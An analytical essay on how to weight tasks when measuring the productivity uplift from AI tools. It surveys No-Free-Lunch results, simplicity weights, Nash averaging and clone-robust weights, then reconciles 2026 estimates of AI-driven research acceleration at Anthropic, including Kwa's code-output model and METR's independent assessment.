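With equal weights, then, a tool that only suggests where to look would have no uplift on average. But the theorems count how many boxes the person opens and ignore how long each one takes, and a tool that opens boxes twice as fast still has an uplift of 2.

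Wolpert stresses that the theorems don't recommend equal weights. He uses them to show that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint worked out exactly which unequal weights also make all methods perform equally well on average. In the example with boxes, the three arrangements with one prize must have the same weight as each other, and so must the three with two prizes. If the prize is more often in the left-hand box, it is better to open that box first.

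Igel and Toussaint argue that real classes of problems are unlikely to meet this condition, partly because a distribution picked at random would almost never meet it. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) objects that the real distribution isn't picked at random. Wolpert adds that knowing the weights are unequal doesn't help you choose a method unless you also know which problems have more weight.

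### Weighting tasks by simplicity

The best-known attempt to give every possible task a weight comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. An agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

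Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The weights add up to a finite total even though there are infinitely many environments. Nobody can add extra tasks to the set, because it already contains every task a computer can simulate.

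Legg and Hutter give the example of a game that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. Suppose this alternating game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 30, though real descriptions would be longer. The alternating game then has a weight of 1/1,024, and chess has a weight of about one billionth. An agent that gets a perfect score in the alternating game and zero in chess scores about a million times as much overall as one that does the reverse. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and a higher one to a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards.

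They justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula that fits the four numbers equally well gives 58. Legg and Hutter think an intelligence test should reward agents for making the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

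Another argument for giving simple problems more weight doesn't depend on what counts as intelligent. If some unknown computer program generated the problem, it is natural to treat all programs of the same length as equally likely, which favors simple problems. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) make this case in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* and point out that weighting all problems equally puts nearly all the weight on patternless ones. They prove that some search methods beat others on average under simplicity weights, but the advantage is small, and no method a computer can run does much better than random search.

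Simplicity weights would give a strange answer for Kwa's example of multiplication and novel-writing. Suppose a program that sets and marks multiplication problems takes 1,000 bits, while one that can tell a good novel from a bad one takes a million. Multiplication would then get $2^{999{,}000}$ times as much weight as novel-writing. If these weights were shares of a person's working time, a tool that made multiplication a billion times faster and novel-writing twice as fast would have an uplift of a billion. *AI GameStore* (2026) raises a similar problem with testing AI on games, since most of the weight would fall on games that people would never build or enjoy.

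The weights also cannot be calculated exactly, because no program can find the length of the shortest description in every case. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledged that this was not straightforward, since a computer can only approach the true value in the limit.

### The choice of reference machine

The shortest description of a task depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the descriptions. Switching to another machine changes every length by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other.

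The weights are powers of two, so a constant of 30 bits can change a task's weight by a factor of up to a billion. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises the same objection to another measure based on program length, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed. Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

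Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be without that restriction. In one of their examples, the agent's first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward forever. Suppose this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight and the remaining 0.1% is shared among all environments as before. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate version of the measure. Yet any agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

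Using similar constructions, Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other choices put AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter designed to get the maximum score, close to the bottom. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped propose, is entirely subjective.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call some of them unnatural. The result would matter much less if someone could say what makes a machine natural. One researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation has no solution. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to imitate on a standard machine leaves the problem of choosing the standard. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests symmetry conditions as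 one desirable property but accepts that such properties are elusive. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) replaces the framework with one that it argues would permit objective claims about performance.

### Ignoring duplicates

Another approach, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), derives the weights from the scores using a two-player game. One player picks a mixture of agents to maximize the score, and the other picks a mixture of tasks to minimize it. At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. The task player's mixture at that point gives the weights, and an agent's average score under them is its Nash average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly.

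Suppose tool A scores 90 on arithmetic and 30 on writing, while tool B scores 40 and 60. At the equilibrium, arithmetic has a weight of 37.5% and both tools score 52.5. With equal weights, A would win by 60 to 50, and adding a copy of the arithmetic test would change the scores to 70 and 46.7. The Nash averages would stay at 52.5, because the two copies would split the 37.5% weight.

But the weights depend on which tools are in the comparison. Adding tool C, with 50 on arithmetic and 80 on writing, raises the weight on arithmetic to 55.6%.

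| Tool | Arithmetic | Writing | Equal weights | Nash average, A and B only | Nash average, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 52.5 | 63.3 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| C | 50 | 80 | 65 | | 63.3 |

A and B were tied until C arrived, and now A is well ahead, though neither tool's scores have changed. So in Arepo's historical series, each new invention could change the ranking of the old ones.

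Balduzzi and colleagues tried the method on published results for 20 agents, including a human, on 54 Atari video games, and the human tied for first place. They suggest that AI agents had appeared better than people because the set of games was skewed towards those that suited the AI agents. However, the method ranks every agent in the equilibrium mixture joint first by construction, so the tie mainly shows that the human did well on some games that were hard for the AI agents.

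The game is even less suitable for speedups. If the scores were the speedups from the invented week, the task player would put all the weight on meetings, where the tool gives a speedup of 1. Every tool that has no effect on meetings and doesn't slow down any other task would then have an average of 1. Balduzzi and colleagues avoided problems of scale by rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1, but rescaling is also a way of choosing weights.

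They also acknowledge that the weights can jump after a tiny change in the scores, and that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with its choice. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that a method that ignores copies cannot mark a task as important, and that the ranking can depend on a few tasks even when data is plentiful. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that an earlier attempt to extend Nash averaging to games with more players lost the guarantee that copies are ignored, and proposes a newer method that has it.

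Exact copies are rare in practice, so near-copies matter more. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) represents each task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together. The method gives equal weight to every location within a chosen radius of at least one task, then splits each location's weight equally among the tasks within that radius of it. A task's final weight is its share of the total.

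Suppose addition is at 0 on a line, multiplication at 0.2 and novel-writing at 10, with a radius of 1. Addition and multiplication share most of their voters, so each gets 26% of the weight, and novel-writing gets 48%. If the radius is 0.1 instead, addition and multiplication share no voters, and all three tasks get a third. Unlike Nash averaging, this method gives the same weights whichever tools are being compared. But somebody has to choose the radius and the distance between any two tasks, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the measure of distance to the user. If the list of tasks grew to fill the whole space, each kind of work would get a weight roughly proportional to the space it occupied, so the weights would depend almost entirely on the choice of distances.

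### Weights taken from people

Records of working hours avoid these difficulties for one person or firm, but they can't supply weights for all possible tasks, because the hours depend on the tools people already have. In the invented week, a tool that speeds up only arithmetic, by a factor of a thousand, has an uplift of 1.11. For someone who already has that tool, a further thousandfold speedup of arithmetic has an uplift of 1.0001. Both figures are correct, because the uplift depends on how much of their time people still spend on arithmetic.

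Working hours also give no weight to tasks that nobody does yet, so today's weights would miss any new tasks people do with future tools. Waiting until people do those tasks doesn't solve this, because the hours they spend on them will then partly depend on the tool being measured.

AI GameStore proposes testing AI on samples from all the games people could design and enjoy, including ones that don't exist yet, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. The equivalent for uplift would be all the work people could come to want. This is closer to what Arepo was asking for than simplicity weights are, but someone would have to estimate what people will want, and the answer would still depend on the tools available.

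*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) gives more weight to abilities that are more strongly linked to general intelligence in tests of people, and blends these weights with a judgment about which abilities the others depend on. The human data make up 60% to 90% of the blend, so an ability weighted 0.30 by the data and 0.10 by the judgment would have a final weight between 0.22 and 0.28. This range is much smaller than the one allowed by the choice of reference machine. However, weights based on human data describe what is central to human minds, and a tool may be valuable for doing what human minds do badly.

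### Whether a purpose-free weighting exists

Human test scores are some of the best evidence that a general weighting might exist. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores. If most tasks drew on one ability, the weights would matter little, since any broad set of tasks would rank people in roughly the same order. Critics reply that the pattern can arise because different tests require overlapping skills. The argument is weaker still for AI tools, because their speedups on different tasks can be almost unrelated, as in Kwa's example.

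Wolpert offers another reason for hope. Scientists argue about whether to prefer simple theories, but nobody disputes that they should test theories on data collected afterwards. This practice works only if some problems are more common than others, so scientists seem to share an implicit weighting of problems that is very hard to write down. However, agreement about how to learn from data does not determine how much weight to give multiplying two numbers relative to writing a novel.

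Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling an AI system "generally intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a task distribution. The proof puts all the weight first on a task the system does well and then on one it does badly. The choice of weights can therefore change whether the system counts as generally intelligent, but weights this extreme don't show that reasonable people would disagree.

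The proposals themselves are stronger evidence against a purpose-free weighting. Simplicity weights depend on a reference machine, Nash averages on the list of tools, similarity weights on a distance measure, and human weights on what people happen to be like or to want. Somebody may still find a natural reference machine, but the resulting weights would probably favour tasks that no one cares about, so they would be objective but of little use to a forecaster or an employer. Weights over all tasks seem more likely to be meaningful only for a stated purpose.

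### Comparisons without agreed weights

Some comparisons don't need agreement on the weights. If one tool is at least as fast as another on every task, its uplift on old tasks is at least as high, whatever the weights. For example, a tool with speedups of 1,000, 5, 2 and 1 on the four tasks of the invented week has a higher uplift than the original, with 1,000, 4, 1.5 and 1, for anyone who does some coding or writing.

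This works only for a stated list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that when the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no agent can do at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, they can construct an environment that rewards whichever one they choose and punishes the other. Similarly, an exam could disqualify anyone who uses a calculator. Giving someone an additional tool should be safer, since they can leave it unused, but METR's first trial suggested that people sometimes use AI even when it slows them down.

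If neither of two tools is faster on every task, it helps to find the weights at which the better tool changes. Suppose a rival to the tool in the invented week has a speedup of 3 on coding instead of 4, and 2 on writing instead of 1.5, with the other speedups unchanged. The rival saves more time for anyone whose old hours of writing were more than half their old hours of coding. The person in the invented week had 12 old hours of writing and 16 of coding, so the rival has the higher uplift, 2.07 against 2.00. Buyers can apply this rule to their own hours without having to agree on one set of weights.

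For a single tool, an analyst can report the range of uplift over a stated set of weights. Majumdar proves that with no limits on the weights, the lowest possible average is the score on the worst task. The range is therefore useful only if people can narrow the weights, for example by agreeing on rough limits for the share of hours spent on each task before the tool was adopted.

| Task | Smallest share | Largest share |
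|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5% | 15% |
| Coding | 30% | 50% |
| Writing | 20% | 40% |
| Meetings | 10% | 30% |

The uplift on old tasks then lies between 1.64 and 2.55. People who accept the speedups but disagree about the exact shares can still agree that the tool saves at least 39% of the time.

Rankings can be more stable than the scores behind them. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well language models use financial tools, originally gave its nine measures equal weight, so the six judged by a language model made up two thirds of the score. Its developers also tried giving the judged and calculated groups of measures equal weight, using the median, and leaving out one measure at a time. The same three models stayed at the top each time, and the full ranking hardly changed. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact weights of the nine measures, but it can't show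 what would happen if the test included other kinds of work.

Publishing separate figures avoids the problem of combining them. Arepo's long history of tools could have one line for calculation, one for writing and one for programming, each starting when people first did that kind of work. A forecaster could extend each line separately and combine them only to answer a particular question, such as how much faster a research team will work, weighting them by how that team divides its hours.

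## Comparing the 2026 figures for Anthropic's researchers

Anthropic publishes figures on how much AI helps its own staff, and this year it let METR study its internal records. The figures range from less than 2 to 12, and they differ in their units, baselines, tasks and type of average.

One of the 2026 figures is an eightfold rise in the code that each person merges (adds to the company's shared code) per day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, output per person barely changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when the models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

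In a March survey, staff also estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the most capable internal model. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

The last figure, from METR, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

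| Figure | Unit | Baseline | Tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, April to June | lines of merged code per day | Anthropic's contributors in 2021–2024 | all merged code | mean per contributor |
| 4, March | self-reported output | the same people without AI | each person's own work | median or geometric mean |
| 12, October | self-reported productivity | the same people without AI | each person's own work | average of votes |
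| 1.9, since October 2025 | yearly rise in benchmark scores | Anthropic's own earlier rise | tests with checkable answers | ratio of two trends |

Kwa calls the March figure a median, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls it a geometric mean. The difference matters when answers vary widely. If five people answer 1, 2, 4, 10 and 50, the median is 4, the geometric mean is 5.3 and the ordinary mean is 13.4. If the October figure is an ordinary mean, a few very large votes could explain part of the rise since March.

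### From code output to researcher uplift

In a July note, Kwa worked out how much more research an eightfold rise in code implies. He defines researcher uplift as the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up at everything, including meetings, to do as well without AI as they now do with it.

Let $M$ be the rise in code output and $\beta$ the share of working time that went on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, $\sigma$, is 1, researchers keep their old timetable and the uplift is

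$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} = 2.83$$

Nobody knows the true $\sigma$, so Kwa also used the substitution formula that gave the invented week its uplift in value. The rise in code output is the speedup on coding, $g$, times the change in coding hours. When researchers divide their time as well as possible, their coding hours change by a factor of $(g/U)^{\sigma-1}$, so

$$M = g \left(\frac{g}{U}\right)^{\sigma-1} = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

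With $M$ fixed at 8, each value of $\sigma$ implies one speedup, one share of time for coding and one uplift.

| $\sigma$ | Speedup on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 2 because two effects nearly cancel. With a high $\sigma$, extra code is more valuable, but researchers have also moved time into coding, so a modest speedup is enough to explain the eightfold output. With a low $\sigma$, extra code is worth less, but the speedup must be very large, which frees a lot of time for other work.

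Kwa shows why the cancellation is so close. Near $\sigma = 1$, raising $\sigma$ by one unit changes the logarithm of the uplift by about

$$\beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right]$$

The bracket is zero when $\ln M = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.39$, and is only 0.08 when $M = 8$. The same method is much less stable for larger rises in output.

| Rise in code output | Uplift at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Uplift at $\sigma = 1$ | Uplift at $\sigma = 2$ |
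|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 30 | 3.54 | 5.48 | 8.47 |

Kwa estimated that output might have passed 10 times the old level by the end of June. If the trend continues, code output alone will soon be a much weaker measure of uplift than it was in the second quarter.

The estimate is also more sensitive to $\beta$ than to $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 1$, the uplift is 2.00 if coding took a third of the old working week and 3.48 if it took 60%. Kwa chose a half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is substantially uncertain about it.

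The eightfold rise rules out some values of $\sigma$. If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double their output of both, by Amdahl's law. A $\sigma$ of 0.3 is possible in principle but would mean that researchers now spend 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa thinks is implausibly low. He concludes that $\sigma$ is probably at least 0.5.

### How much the extra code is worth

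Kwa's first calculation treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. He therefore separated the two and assumed that the high-stakes speedup is the cube root of the low-stakes speedup. If each kind took half of the old coding time, an eightfold output implies speedups of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.49. Varying the low-stakes share from 30% to 90% gives uplifts from 2.66 down to 2.33. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 falls in this range.

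AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, which used AI models from early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added about 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4, and with that figure the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains so much. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8.0 times. For verbosity to account for most of that rise, the newer models would have to be far wordier than earlier ones, and people's impressions suggest that they aren't. This is a good argument about the later growth, but it doesn't show how much of the first 2.5-fold increase came from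 verbosity. Kwa adds that busy researchers may stop reading the code, which could let it bloat further.

Some of the new code is for Cadillac tasks, and Kwa supposes it might be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If half of the new output were worth 10% of normal code, the eightfold rise would equal 4.4 times as much normal code, and the square root of that is 2.10. But this may overcorrect, since each extra line is already worth less than the one before in the substitution formula, at least when $\sigma$ is low.

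The assumption that researchers divide their time well is harder to test. A reader of Kwa's note on LessWrong, a discussion site, suggested that this assumption may amount to assuming nobody writes wasted code. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and AI makes coding ten times as fast. The best plan is to cut coding from 50% of the week to 24%, which yields 4.8 times as much code and an uplift of 2.31. If researchers instead spend 40% of the week coding because they enjoy working with agents, they write eight times as much code, but their uplift is only 2.09. Someone who saw the eightfold output and assumed good planning would calculate an uplift of 2.75. Kwa thinks this error probably grows as uplift grows.

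The mean per contributor can also be misleading. Suppose nine of ten contributors write twice as much code as before and the tenth, who runs many agents, writes 62 times as much. The mean is 8, which gives an uplift of 2.83 by the square-root rule. Applying the rule to each contributor gives 1.41 for the nine and 7.87 for the tenth, for an average of 2.06. The mean also depends on who has started or stopped coding, because Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. Kwa thinks this probably didn't change the figure much.

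Nate Rush, one of the colleagues at METR who disagree with Kwa, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's researchers produce closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The square root of 2.5 is 1.58, well below Kwa's threshold of 2. Kwa gives two reasons why the true uplift could be higher. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The code figure also covers only about the first half of the second quarter.

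Rush's corrections are plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic has the data to test them. The code record supports an uplift of between about 1.5 and 3 in the second quarter. Uncertainty about the value of the code accounts for more of that range than uncertainty about the elasticity does.

### From faster researchers to faster research

Faster researchers don't speed up research by the same factor, because AI research also needs computing power, or compute. A researcher who can now set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for processors to run it. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks the speed of research is roughly

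$$R = L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is the speedup of researchers' labour and $C$ is the increase in compute. With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research $2.83^{0.55} = 1.77$ times as fast.

| Researcher uplift | Where it comes from | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | Rush's 2.5 times as much real code | 1.29 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's central estimate | 1.66 |
| 4 | March survey | 2.14 |
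| 12 | October polls | 3.92 |

This conversion can explain why Anthropic's official estimate was lower than Kwa's 2.83. In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model) put the acceleration due to AI "well short of" a doubling, but Anthropic was estimating the speed of research as a whole. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5 before AI doubled that speed, and Kwa thinks that would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

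A threshold based only on AI's contribution also leaves out growth in compute. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast as now, yet Anthropic would only just have reached its threshold of 2.

The exponents are one researcher's estimate. An uplift of 2.83 would speed up research by a factor of 1.52 if labour's exponent were 0.4 instead of 0.55, and by a factor of 2.07 if it were 0.7.

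### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided this conversion by measuring how fast the models improved. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not test the unreleased models themselves.

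According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated how fast the index rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025, and divided the later rate by the earlier one. The result was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the last year brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, had been 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher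 estimate to the inclusion of new models that Anthropic hasn't released.

The interval is too narrow to cover all the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it allows only for errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ratio of two growth rates also depends on whether a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If the index rose 10 points a year before and 19 points a year after, but each newer point were worth only 0.7 of an old one, the acceleration would be 1.33 instead of 1.9.

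Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.

The index mostly contains tasks whose answers a computer or marking scheme can check, and AI has improved fastest on such tasks. Suppose they make up half of the work that matters, and progress on the other half, which needs more judgment, has not sped up. The overall acceleration would then be 1.45 instead of 1.9. METR says it may have overestimated progress because of this focus, but it also found that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. METR therefore limits its overall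 conclusion to well-specified tasks. It judges that Anthropic is improving its models on these tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Most of the team shared this view, but some disagreed.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The rate was 1.9 times as high, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.72. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but thought other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

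The interviews give some idea of how AI might have this effect. Brinsa reports that one researcher used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tries far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

A finding by Epoch AI is a reason for caution about the 80%. Its index sped up relative to the trend since 2023, apparently because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A new training method can therefore steepen the trend even if AI gives researchers no help. METR's earlier period already includes some reasoning models, so this objection weakens the estimate of AI's share but doesn't refute it.

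Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The withheld material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The published benchmark analysis supports an acceleration, but the judgment that AI caused most of it rests heavily on METR's reading of evidence the public hasn't seen.

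METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the effect of AI on research at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR told readers the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

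### Which figures conflict

Eight times as much code is compatible with a doubled rate of progress. Kwa's 2.83 speedup for researchers becomes a 1.77 speedup for research, close to the 1.72 that METR's numbers imply for AI's share. The match is partly luck, because Kwa's figure covers only coding in the second quarter, while METR's covers everything Anthropic's staff do with AI in October. The baselines differ too, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI made research 1.2 times as fast then, a further factor of 1.72 would mean research now goes 2.06 times as fast as it would without AI.

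The March survey is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Code output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level. If coding took up half of the old week and $\sigma = 1$, an uplift of 4 would require researchers to produce 2.8 times as much non-coding work too, and more if each line of code was worth less than before. Under Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 4 would also have made research 2.14 times as fast, which contradicts the statement a few weeks later that AI's contribution was well short of a doubling.

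In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that if the 4 were literal, Anthropic would be indifferent between its current position and one in which all its technical staff had no AI but worked four hours for every hour they work now. He thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help this much. Anthropic had described the survey result as consistent with its own experience of the model, so at least one of its two statements has to be read less literally.

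Taken literally, the October polls conflict even more. An uplift of 12 would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above the highest rate that METR said would not surprise it. Labour's exponent would have to be about 0.22 instead of 0.55 for the result to match AI's 1.72. Even if code output had doubled again since the second quarter, to 16 times the old level, the rest of researchers' work would need to have grown ninefold to give an uplift of 12. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

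The most likely explanation is that the voters were thinking of the tasks they now give to AI. If so, their answers are closer to the uplift on new tasks than to the uplift in value, a distinction METR made in its own survey. The polls would still be evidence that staff find each new model more useful than the last, though the doubling since Mythos 5 could also reflect a change in who voted.
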